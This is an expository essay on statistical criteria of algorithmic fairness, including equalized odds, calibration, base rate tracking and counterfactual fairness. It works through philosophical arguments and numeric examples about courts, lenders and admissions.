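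Suppose 150 people are known to qualify for a trip with 120 places. A fair lottery gives each of them, man or woman, a 20% chance of missing out. But if the organizer can't tell who qualifies, equalizing these chances may require treating people differently even though the evidence about them is the same. Long thinks equal error rates seem fair because people wrongly apply an intuition about the first situation to the second. Hedden reaches a similar conclusion with his coin flips in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

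Long thinks error rates can matter indirectly. If each wrongful detention does more damage in a community that already has many, the court should use a higher cutoff there. The additional harm justifies the higher cutoff, and would do so even if the groups had equal base rates. Barocas and colleagues could accept much of this, since they use error rates only as a rough guide to such harm.

### What the defenders want to equalize

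Several defenders replace equal error rates with a different requirement. The encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Fairness* describes proposals by Hellman, by Babic and Johnson King, and by Lazar and Stone. In 2023, the philosopher David Gray Grant proposed a revised version of equalized odds. Loi and colleagues defend the original formula only under certain conditions.

| Defender | What counts as a violation | Is it still R ⊥ A \| Y? |
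|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Weighing the costs of errors differently for different groups | No |
| Babic and Johnson King | Caring less about one group than another | No |
| Lazar and Stone | Lower accuracy for a disadvantaged group, if improvement is possible at a reasonable cost to others | No |
| Grant | Unequal chances of a favourable decision for equally qualified people | Only if Y records who was qualified at the time |
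| Loi and colleagues | Unequal prospects for people with an equal claim to a benefit | Yes, if Y determines the claim and the decision is the benefit |

Hellman, like Babic and Johnson King, looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the court example, this is 200 to 100 in group a and 80 to 160 in group b. The ratio is four times as high in group a only because the groups' risks differ, since the court used the same cutoff for everyone. The higher ratio therefore doesn't show that the court cares less about wrongly detaining members of group a. Hellman accordingly treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Babic and Johnson King treat them as prima facie evidence, which the court can still try to explain. Estimating the court's cutoffs, as Simoiu and colleagues do for the police, is a more direct way to find out whether it weighs errors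 equally.

Whether a model violates Lazar and Stone's principle depends on the group's history and on what the developer could have done. If accuracy is measured by the area under the ROC curve, the predictions for Broward County don't violate the principle, because they are slightly more accurate for Black defendants. A lender that has long refused to serve a group might violate the principle, because it has few records of the group's members and may be unable to tell reliable borrowers from the rest. Infra-marginality would be a poor excuse, because the lender's own past conduct explains why its risk estimates vary so little within the group. If the lender can afford better data, it should get them.

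Grant compares people who are equally qualified when the decision is made, whatever they do later. The court in the example releases everyone with a 20% risk of reoffending and detains everyone with a 60% risk. If a low enough risk is what qualifies a defendant for release, the court satisfies this version of separation exactly. Grant's version avoids the objection that accurate predictions with a single cutoff lead to unequal error rates.

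A real court must infer risk from evidence, and the evidence may be misleading more often for one group. Suppose 100 defendants from a rich neighbourhood and 100 from a poor one all have a low risk, but 90 of the first group and 60 of the second have a steady job and a permanent address. A court that releases only people with both will detain 10 defendants from the rich neighbourhood and 40 from the poor one. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often lack the records that would distinguish them from others in their group, even when they are just as unlikely to reoffend.

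This explains what seems wrong with unequal errors better than the original formula does, but it is much harder to test. An auditor can see who reoffended, but not each person's chance of reoffending. Somebody also has to decide how low a defendant's risk must be to qualify for release. And Grant's version can still conflict with calibration when base rates differ.

Separation is also limited because people's qualifications may themselves result from unfair treatment. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns that equalized odds can miss unfairness when a protected attribute causes the qualifications. For example, if schools exclude girls from advanced mathematics, an engineering college could satisfy separation by admitting equally prepared men and women at the same rate, even though the exclusion left few women prepared.

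### Prediction and recognition

The case for equal error rates is simpler in recognition tasks. Someone who tries to unlock a phone with their face either is or isn't the owner. Suppose the phone fails to recognize 1% of White owners and 10% of Black owners. All owners equally deserve access to their own phones, so nothing about the Black owners could justify the gap. Here Y determines what each person is entitled to, and R ⊥ A | Y is a plausible requirement of fairness. Barocas and colleagues add that such tasks often involve little unavoidable uncertainty, so we can usually expect a developer to reduce the gap with better data or equipment.

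A criminal trial also concerns a fact that already exists, namely whether the defendant committed the crime. An innocent defendant has a claim to acquittal, whatever the evidence suggests. Loi and colleagues imagine courts that convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent White men. They consider this unfair even if race doesn't cause the difference, as long as the cause is reliably correlated with race.

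Predicting reoffending is different because the outcome lies in the future. Of two defendants with a 60% risk, one may reoffend and the other may not, even if the court could have found no difference between them. If chance explains the difference in outcome, the second defendant had no stronger claim to release when the court decided. Separation still puts the two in different categories and compares the second with everyone else who did not reoffend, including people whose risk was only 20%. This is a good reason to reject exact separation as a general requirement for predictions, but a weaker reason to ignore a gap in error rates between groups, because a court rarely knows how much of its error is due to chance and how much to poor evidence.

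Long's grading example is more like face recognition than risk scoring, because each paper already deserves an A or a B when the teacher grades it. This may be why the objections to his example are stronger than the objections to his general argument about risk.

### Detention and offers of help

How much an error matters also depends on how an institution uses the prediction. Suppose that instead of detaining everyone with a risk above 50%, the court offers them job training that could help them avoid reoffending. The numbers in the first table stay the same, but a false positive is now someone who receives training without needing it. The more serious error is failing to offer training to someone who would otherwise reoffend. The court makes this error for 25% of such people in group a and 57% in group b, so group b now suffers more from the errors, whereas group a did when the court detained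 people.

To equalize the error rates as before, the court would withdraw the offer from a third of the high-risk people in group a and make it to 100 low-risk people in group b. Long uses a similar case, in which the government gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. If the base rate is higher among Black defendants, equal false positive rates would require a higher cutoff for them, so some would get nothing while White defendants with the same risk received money. Long concludes that equal false positive rates can't be a general requirement of fairness, because in this case they would harm the disadvantaged group.

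Loi and colleagues accept such a result in their own example, in which a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. They assume that only this need justifies the payment and that every child benefits equally from it, so their principle requires separation. If Black children are more likely to leave school, White recipients will on average need the money less than Black recipients. They admit that this is counterintuitive, but point out that violating separation would also be counterintuitive.

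Long's position is more convincing when the city has good estimates of need, because it is hard to explain to a high-risk child why the money went to a child at lower risk. But if the city overlooks 57% of the children in need in one group and 25% in another, it should find out whether better information would identify more of the children it misses. The failure of separation is a reason to investigate, even if the city shouldn't enforce separation by moving the cutoffs.

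In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann describes a system built with Allegheny County's Department of Human Services to offer people rental assistance proactively. For such a system, the share of people in need who receive no offer matters more than the share of people not in need who receive one. Baumann also identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off. An auditor can check for this by comparing how many people in each subgroup would gain or lose help if the institution equalized its error rates.

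## Judging sufficiency: whether a score means the same for everyone

Suppose that among defendants with a court risk score of 7, White defendants have a 30% chance of reoffending and Black defendants have a 50% chance. A judge who sees only the score will treat them alike despite their different risks, and one who knows about the difference can correct for it only by considering each defendant's race. If the score satisfies sufficiency, defendants who score 7 have the same chance of reoffending in both groups, so the judge no longer has this reason to consider race.

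Many writers describe sufficiency as the requirement that a score "mean the same thing" for every group. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that this property bears mainly on what a decision maker should believe about a person, and less on what they should do. Sufficiency also matters to the argument for a single cutoff, because a court that applies one cutoff to scores that mean different things for two groups holds those groups to different standards.

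Sufficiency fits the narrow view of equality of opportunity, which concerns only people's current qualifications. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that the narrow view has little moral content beyond consistency, because it is compatible with almost any goal the decision maker chooses. The same is true of sufficiency, which treats the choice of outcome as given.

### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden tests eleven criteria on a prediction that he considers perfectly fair. Each person gets a random coin and a random room, A or B. The coins are biased, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A forecaster uses the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. The forecaster ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden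 assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | People | Heads | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, label 0.75 | 12 | 9 | Heads |
| Room A, label 0.125 | 8 | 1 | Tails |
| Room B, label 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Heads |
| Room B, label 0.4 | 10 | 4 | Tails |

In each room, 10 of the 20 people get heads, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility results don't apply. Ten of the eleven criteria still fail.

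| What Hedden's criteria compare | Room A | Room B | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heads at each score (calibration) | 75% at 0.75, 12.5% at 0.125 | 60% at 0.6, 40% at 0.4 | Sufficiency of the score |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 | Separation |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 | Separation |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% | Separation |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% | Separation |
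| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% | Sufficiency of the prediction |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% | Sufficiency of the prediction |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 | None |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% | None |
| Share with a prediction of heads | 60% | 50% | Independence |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 | None (Thorndike's rule) |

The gaps arise because room A contains clearer cases than room B, which is infra-marginality again. Calibration can't fail in this example, because the labels are the true chances.

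Nobody in room A has the same score as anybody in room B, but Hedden's result doesn't depend on this. Suppose ten people with coins labelled 0.9 joined each room, and nine of the ten in each room got heads. A score of 0.9 would then mean the same in both rooms, and the other ten criteria would still fail.

Sufficiency holds for the score but not for the yes-or-no prediction, since a prediction of heads comes true 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. In the COMPAS debate, Hedden's argument may help someone who defends the ten-level score on the grounds that each level implied roughly the same risk for Black and White defendants. It doesn't support Northpointe's comparison of defendants with a higher-risk label, which relies on predictive values. Hedden argues that fairness requires neither equal predictive values nor equal error rates, the measure ProPublica used.

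### What the coins prove

The coin case directly supports only the claim that the other ten criteria are not necessary for fairness. One fair prediction that violates them is enough to show this, even if the example is unrealistic.

The case doesn't prove that calibration is necessary for fairness, and Hedden says only that it may be. The encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Fairness* reports his view without this reservation. He takes calibration seriously because, he thinks, if the same score were evidence of different chances in two groups, using it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He adds that this reasoning may support only sufficiency, not the further requirement that scores match the true frequencies. He also doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, which might require that an algorithm not use group membership or close proxies for it.

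Hedden accepts that the other criteria can still be useful, because a gap in error rates can be evidence that an algorithm relies on group membership or has some other fault. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

Hedden's argument concerns predictions, and a fair prediction can still lead to harmful decisions. He would often prefer to address the harm by changing something other than the predictions, such as the cutoffs or the law. He compares this with a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but burdens poor drivers most. A city could keep the charge and lower taxes for people with low incomes. If no such remedy is feasible, he accepts that there can be good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself. A court therefore can't justify its detention policy merely by showing that its scores are like the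 predictions in Hedden's coin example.

### Predictions from other people's data

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects that Hedden's example involves an unusual kind of prediction. Someone can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to predict what he will do from what other people did. The developers of COMPAS, for example, used data on thousands of defendants.

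A car insurer could set a driver's premium from her own accident record or from the records of other people of her age and sex. If it uses other people's records, she may pay for accidents she did nothing to cause. Viganò and colleagues think such predictions need a justification, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Other considerations can outweigh this claim, as when an emergency doctor relies on statistics about a patient's race to save the patient's life. A court might justify its predictions by the crimes it prevents, but perhaps only if the harm from its mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equalized odds could then be part of what makes the predictions fair.

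Viganò and colleagues claim only that a case about coins can't rule out equalized odds, not that equalized odds is the right condition. But Hedden also describes a version without coins. Suppose a calibrated algorithm predicts default from borrowers' financial records, and someone then assigns the borrowers to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, yet the algorithm doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room. Such algorithms can learn from other people's records, so the source of the data doesn't explain why equal error rates should matter. A better explanation would have to start from the difference between rooms and groups such as races.

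### Artificial and real groups

According to *Algorithmic Fairness*, Grant and Lazar and Stone all think that a model's fairness depends partly on the social situation of the people it scores. Lazar and Stone argue that past injustice can give us reasons to care about a model's accuracy that don't apply "in every logically possible world". Hedden accepts that the rooms in his example have no history of oppression and don't influence how the coins land, but he replies that a single counterexample is still enough.

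This reply works against anyone who demands equal error rates for every conceivable grouping, but not against someone who demands them only for groups that have suffered injustice, because the coin case contains no such group. Nobody in room B has a complaint partly because a lottery assigned the coins and rooms, so everyone faced the same chance of a wrong prediction beforehand. That explanation doesn't carry over to racial groups, because people don't enter them by a lottery that is independent of their circumstances.

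Defenders of separation still have to explain why a history of injustice calls for equal error rates in particular. Grant recommends something different from the original separation formula, and so do Lazar and Stone.

### Films and parole

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use a score. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which in their examples means leaving members of a socially important group worse off.

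In one example, a recommendation service gives each film a score, which viewers take to be their chance of enjoying it. A film they enjoy is worth 1 to them, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of enjoyment is p, watching is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so viewers should watch films with a score above 0.5.

Suppose the scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Women enjoy 60% of the films that score 0.6, and men enjoy 30%. Watching one of these films is worth 0.2 on average to a woman and −0.4 to a man. Men who trust the scores waste their time, and Loi and Heitz consider this discrimination. Giving men and women equal numbers of bad recommendations wouldn't solve the problem. If women's bad recommendations have a 40% chance of pleasing them and men's have a 10% chance, watching one leaves a woman 0.2 worse off on average and a man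 0.8 worse off.

In the other example, a judge deciding on parole has calibrated scores but uses different cutoffs for men and women to equalize error rates. As a result, the chance that someone labeled high-risk would reoffend differs between men and women. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not reoffend. Men and women who would not reoffend are equally likely to suffer this harm, so they conclude that the judge doesn't discriminate, even though the label violates sufficiency.

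The parole example is the weaker of the two because the underlying score is still calibrated. Only the label violates sufficiency, and Hedden's argument already allows that. The conclusion also depends on whose harm one averages. When the court in the section on separation equalized its false positive rates at 22%, it wrongly detained 133 of the 1,000 defendants in group a and 160 of the 1,000 in group b, so the harm averaged over all defendants was greater in group b. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that their result may not hold if one averages over everybody.

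The film example is a better argument for calibration because the viewers assume that a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance. If the service told men that it means a 30% chance for them, they could make good choices again. Miscalibrated scores are most dangerous when the people relying on them don't know how to correct them.

### Emily's score

Telling men what a score of 0.6 means for them assumes that it means the same for all men. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2025) argues that calibration can't determine what an individual's score means, because everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, everyone has a risk score of 8, which corresponds to an 80% risk. The table shows the share of people with the predicted outcome in each of eight equally large groups.

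| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for both Black people and White people, so the score is calibrated by race. It is also calibrated by age, and by race and age combined. But it is not calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

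Emily is a 20-year-old White woman. Her risk appears to be 80% if we classify her by race or by age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. A person's probability depends on which group we compare them with, and there is no agreed method for choosing the group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have discussed it since John Venn's work on probability in the nineteenth century.

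Calibration by race would establish what every score means only if race were the right reference class for everyone. In that case, no further fact about a defendant, such as being over 65 or having a disability, could change a judge's estimate, which Hu considers very unlikely. She adds that a court with a method for finding each defendant's reference class could look up the rate for that class directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the scores. Testing calibration in more groups can improve the predictions, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group.

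A defender of calibration might make the weaker claim that a score of 8 means the same, on average, for Black people as for White people. Hu accepts this but calls it "cold comfort" to the individuals who receive the scores. Hedden's defence instead concerns unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. Hu replies that an algorithm typically combines many features, and that no statistic of this kind can show which of a person's groups, if any, explains a faulty score. If Emily's score is too high, the table doesn't show whether this is because she is a woman, because she is 20, or because of something the table leaves out.

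Hu is right that "means the same for everyone" overstates what sufficiency guarantees. The formula Y ⊥ A | R means only that learning someone's race doesn't help a judge predict the outcome if the judge already knows the score. This holds in her example when the judge knows only the score, but race becomes informative once the judge also knows the defendant's sex. Among men, the outcome occurs for 90% of Black defendants and 95% of White defendants, while among women it occurs for 70% and 65%, respectively. A score can therefore satisfy sufficiency by race overall but violate it among men and among women.

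A failed test is still informative under Hu's argument. Suppose a score of 8 corresponded to an 80% risk for White defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants. Judges who took the score at face value would overestimate the risk of Black defendants on average, whatever the right reference class for each of them is. Hu allows that calibration may have some other connection to fairness, and that people who use it only to look for further problems can keep doing so.

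### Which groups matter

Another possible reply to Hu is that only some groups matter morally. Race and gender have limited people's chances in many areas of life, and children tend to inherit racial disadvantage from their parents, as *Relative notions of fairness* points out. Loi and Heitz mention people with even house numbers as a group with no social meaning. A score that is slightly wrong for them does not add to any such pattern, so a court could test calibration by race and gender and ignore house numbers.

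This is a good reason for choosing certain groups, but the court would then be using calibration to prevent systematic disadvantage rather than to guarantee what an individual's score means. Race can be very important for justice even if it isn't the best evidence of Emily's risk.

The reply also doesn't justify the score in Hu's example, which is wrong by 12.5 percentage points for both men and women. It doesn't settle which combinations of race, sex and other characteristics to test. Hu worries that comparing average members of large groups tends to neglect the people who are most marginalized within them.

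### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva also thinks that only socially significant groups matter, but he rejects calibration as a requirement even for those. In his counterexample, which Hu reproduces, an algorithm scores young and old drivers by their credit rating alone. The four groups are equally large.

| | Risk score | True risk, young drivers | True risk, old drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
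| Bad credit | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |
| Average | 7.5% | 3.75% | 3.75% |

Sufficiency fails at both scores. A score of 5% implies a higher risk for young drivers, and a score of 10% implies a higher risk for old ones. Eva nevertheless considers the algorithm fair to both age groups, because the errors offset each other. His criterion, base rate tracking, compares only averages, and it holds here because the young and old drivers have the same average score and the same base rate. It is based on the idea that a lender shouldn't treat one group as much riskier than another unless it is.

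*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. As an extreme example, suppose half of each of two groups would repay a loan. In the first group, a lender gives a score of 1 to everyone who would repay and 0 to everyone who would default. In the second, it reverses these scores. Both groups have an average score of 0.5 and a base rate of 50%, so base rate tracking holds even though every score in the second group is wrong.

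Hu objects that fairness on average does not help an old driver with good credit. He gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and he gains nothing when old drivers with bad credit get the same score as safer young drivers. She also thinks the algorithm is unfair to young drivers, because it separates them by a credit rating that is unrelated to their risk. *Algorithmic Fairness* questions Eva's further claim that differences in risk must always appear in the scores. Many people think it is fair for airports to screen everyone's bags, even though passengers differ in risk.

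### Calibrated scores that exclude a group

Calibration rules out backwards scores, but a lender can satisfy it even if its scores predict repayment far better in one group than in another. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay. The lender has excellent records on the first group and predicts perfectly who will repay. It has no useful records on the second group, so it gives everyone in it a score of 0.5. It then lends to everyone who scores above 0.6.

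| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 500 people at 1, 500 at 0 | 1,000 people at 0.5 |
| Would repay, at each score | 100% and 0% | 50% |
| Loans | 500 | 0 |
| Repayers without a loan | 0 | 500 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, but no score occurs in both, so a test of sufficiency cannot compare the groups' outcomes at the same score. Independence and separation both fail, even though the base rates are equal. The lender would pass the calibration test whether it lacked records on the second group by accident or had discarded them to exclude its members.

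Testing the decisions instead of the scores would, in principle, expose the problem. Every rejected applicant in the first group would have defaulted, but only half of those in the second group would have. But the lender never lends to the second group, so its own records would not contain this evidence.

Hedden's two rooms differ in the same way, since room A's coins are easier to predict than room B's. But a coin's label already contains everything the forecaster could use, whereas the lender might be able to learn more about its applicants. The 500 rejected repayers can complain that the lender didn't try to learn more, and the strength of their complaint depends on what better information would have cost. Calibration is therefore far from sufficient for fairness, though it may still be necessary.

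### Why ordinary training often produces sufficiency

Developers often satisfy sufficiency without trying to, because a violation is a prediction error that ordinary training can remove. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups score 0.6, but 70% of the first group and 50% of the second repay. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the average squared difference between score and outcome is 0.24. Changing the scores to 0.7 for the first group and 0.5 for the second lowers it to 0.23. Training that minimizes this error therefore tends to move the scores apart, if the data contain enough information to tell the groups apart.

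The most accurate possible score has no error of this kind left to remove, so it is calibrated for every group identifiable from people's recorded features. This explains why Barocas and colleagues' census model was nearly calibrated by race and sex without any fairness constraint. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and they checked it on people left out of the training data.

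Training can't achieve this if the data don't reveal group membership. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. A forecaster who ignores the rooms has no basis for giving people different scores, and no single score is right for both rooms. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to groups, Hedden would rather drop the blindness requirement. In a paper on the trade-off between sufficiency and separation, Benger and Ligett prove more generally that full sufficiency may be impossible when the data don't fully encode the protected attribute.

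A model can also predict poorly for a small group whose features relate to the outcome differently, because most of its training data come from other people. A failed sufficiency test can alert the developer to this problem. A pass means less, because it may only show that the developer trained an accurate model on data that reveal people's groups. If the groups have different base rates, the same training will also lead the model to violate independence, and to violate separation unless its predictions are perfect.

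## Asking what caused a disparity

At the end of their chapter on moral ideas of fairness, Barocas and colleagues point out that conditional independence statements can't express why a disparity arose or what an intervention would change. A formula such as R ⊥ A | Y describes only how often things occur together, so lenders with identical records get the same result even if they rejected people for different reasons.

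### Two lenders with the same records

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved this limit in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the paper that introduced equalized odds. They describe two scenarios with different causes but the same statistics. An arrow below means that one variable influences another.

In the first scenario, group membership affects whether people repay, and people who repay tend to build better financial records (A → Y → record). Membership also affects something irrelevant to repayment, such as the language people speak at home. In the second, membership affects wealth, and wealth alone determines a person's chance of repaying (A → wealth → Y).

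This example simplifies the original construction by replacing its bell curves with 100 applicants from each group. At the first lender, 80 applicants from group a and 20 from group b would repay. In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have a good record. The most accurate score combines the record with the applicant's group, or with language as a stand-in for group. The second lender looks only at wealth. Group a has 68 wealthy applicants and 32 of middling wealth, while group b has 32 of middling wealth and 68 who are poor.

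| Score | Group a: repay, default | Group b: repay, default | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 64, 4 | 0, 0 | Group a with a good record | Wealthy |
| 50% | 16, 16 | 16, 16 | Group a with a poor record, group b with a good one | Middling wealth |
| 6% | 0, 0 | 4, 64 | Group b with a poor record | Poor |

Suppose both lenders accept only applicants who score 94%. Each accepts 68% of group a and nobody from group b, so independence fails. Each accepts 80% of the people in group a who repay and none of those in group b, so separation fails. Both scores satisfy sufficiency, because 50% is the only score that occurs in both groups, and in each group half the people with that score repay. Any other criterion based only on A, R and Y must also give the two lenders the same result.

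We can still judge the two lenders differently on moral grounds. The first rejects people from group b because of their group, even though their records are as good as those of the people it accepts from group a. The second applies the same wealth standard to everyone, so anyone who objects to it has to object to lending based on wealth or to whatever made group b poorer.

Both lenders could satisfy separation by accepting the 68 people from group a who score 94% and the 32 from group b who score 50%. Each would then accept 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. The first lender would be accepting everyone with a good record, regardless of group. The second would have to start considering group membership, because it would accept people of middling wealth from group b and reject them from group a. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

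More data wouldn't necessarily help, because Hardt and colleagues show that even data on all the features could fit both diagrams. The auditor has to know what the features represent and which of them influence which. For this reason, Hardt and colleagues present their criterion as a way to find concerns that need scrutiny, and say that neither passing nor failing it proves anything about fairness.

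### Paths from sex to admission

Causal criteria use a diagram of this kind, called a causal graph, to trace the paths by which A influences the decision. The usual example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Barocas and colleagues reproduce the figures for the six largest departments.

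| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 60% | 68% | 520 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together, these six departments admitted 44% of men and 30% of women, but four of them admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. A plausible causal graph has two paths from sex to admission, one direct and one through choice of department.

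We can measure the indirect path by applying each department's admission rate for men to the women who applied there. About 30% of the women would have been admitted, the same share as actually were, so on this graph the choice of department explains practically the whole gap.

The calculation assumes that nothing else influences both the choice of department and admission. If applicants' state of residence influences both, men and women in the same department may tend to come from different states, and comparing their admission rates could create a false difference or hide a real one. The data also don't include qualifications. If the women who applied to engineering were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination.

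Even if the numbers are right, the indirect path may still be unfair. The original study attributed this path to women's earlier socialization and education. But women might also have avoided a department because its advertising was hostile or because they knew it treated them badly. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, race affected employment through a high school diploma requirement, and the Supreme Court counted that path against the employer. The absence of a direct path is also weak evidence of fairness, because a committee can infer an applicant's sex from a personal statement.

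Some discrimination doesn't appear in the graph, because every variable in it describes an applicant. For example, the graph wouldn't show a decision by the university to cut funding for departments that attract women.

Once people agree on a graph and on which paths are acceptable, the fairness requirement can often be written as another conditional independence statement. In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) imagine a college that predicts which students will drop out. The college allows race to influence the prediction through admission test scores, but not through family income. In their graph, this requirement reduces to R ⊥ A | test score. The causal reasoning justifies conditioning on the test score. If some unrecorded factor influenced both test scores and the prediction, this formula might no longer be the right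 test.

### When separation makes sense

Baer and colleagues also use graphs to explain when a predictor can be expected to satisfy separation. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach programmers, and programmers visit a certain technical website equally often whatever their sex. The graph is A → Y → visits, where A is sex and Y is whether someone is a programmer. Visits are independent of sex given Y, so a score based on visits satisfies separation. Hardt and colleagues' first scenario has the same form, as do many recognition tasks, where the thing to be recognized causes the features.

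Most predictions are about the future, so the features come before the outcome, as wealth does in A → wealth → Y. Knowing whether someone repaid doesn't tell us exactly how wealthy they were, because luck also affects repayment. Wealth can therefore still differ by sex or race among people with the same outcome, and a score based on wealth will usually violate separation.

A score can violate separation even if it uses only a feature that has nothing to do with group membership. Suppose a lottery gives half of each group a low interest rate and the other half a high one. In group a, 90% of borrowers repay at the low rate and 70% at the high rate. In group b, 50% repay at the low rate and 10% at the high rate. A score that predicts repayment from the interest rate alone satisfies independence, because the low rate is equally common in both groups. But 56% of the repayers in group a have the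 low rate, compared with 83% in group b, so the distribution of scores among repayers differs between the groups.

Baer and colleagues conclude that separation is "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion". They prefer to compare people who had the same chance of the outcome, much as Guion proposed for employment in 1966, though they admit that this chance is generally unknown. Their graphs show that accurate predictions from earlier features seldom satisfy separation, but the people who suffer more errors may still have a claim to better treatment. Hardt and colleagues knew that their criterion could require a correction for group membership. They defended it because it shifts the burden of uncertainty to the decision maker, who can invest in better predictions.

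### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual criteria require that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the best-known one in *Counterfactual Fairness* and demonstrated it by predicting success in law school.

Checking this takes more than changing an entry in the data. Suppose a college admits applicants with a test score of at least 75, and someone from group b scores 70. Assume that better schooling adds 10 points to the score of everyone in group a, and that the rest depends on personal factors unrelated to group. The calculation has three steps:

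1. Use what we know about the applicant to infer her personal factors, which here are worth 70 points.
2. Change her group to a in the model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group. Her score becomes 80, and the college would have admitted her.

The college's rule therefore fails. It would pass if the college subtracted 10 points from every score in group a, or used only information that group membership doesn't influence.

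People often mistake the second step for the whole procedure. In a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiff's expert estimated that an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 36% chance if he were White, 77% if Hispanic and 95% if African American, with all his other characteristics unchanged. Barocas and colleagues point out that this is a test of conditional statistical parity on a model of Harvard's decisions. It would be a valid counterfactual only if race influenced none of the other characteristics, which they consider implausible.

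The result also depends on assumptions that no data can confirm. Suppose half of each group passes a test. One model assumes that everyone who passes would also have passed as a member of the other group, while another assumes that they would all have failed. Both models predict the same pass rates, even in an experiment that could assign people to groups at random. But a college that admits everyone who passes is counterfactually fair to all its applicants in the first model and to none in the second.

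Even the direction of an arrow can be uncertain. Religion may influence how much education people get, but education may also lead people to leave their religion. Between about 20% and 40% of respondents to an American survey changed their reported religion at least once in four years. Holding education fixed hides part of religion's effect if religion influences education, but removes a misleading correlation if education influences religion.

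Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness adds much to independence, also called demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt (2022) argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that an algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

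The test example supports Silva, since the college admits half of each group in both models but is counterfactually fair in only one. An insurance example from Baer and colleagues shows that decisions can also be counterfactually fair when average outcomes differ between groups. Suppose personality influences both people's religion and their driving, and an insurer sets prices by past traffic tickets. Changing a customer's religion would not change the price, yet average prices may differ between religions. Rosenblatt's first result therefore also needs the assumption that nothing influences both group membership and the decision.

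### Can race or sex vary on its own?

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the causal test of discrimination as checking whether a person would have been treated better if their race, and only their race, had been different. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Smart observe that somebody first has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and decide what makes them similar to ours.

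In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) go further and argue that the question itself is confused. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that we can change one arrow or variable without changing the other relations. This assumption holds for a machine with separate parts, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it holds for social categories.

They begin with religion. Suppose we draw arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and the authority of the Pope. Modularity then implies that if all Catholics attended a Saturday service at a synagogue instead of Mass, being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. But these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. The relation is constitutive, like that between a water molecule and its hydrogen atoms, since a molecule that loses one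 of them is no longer water.

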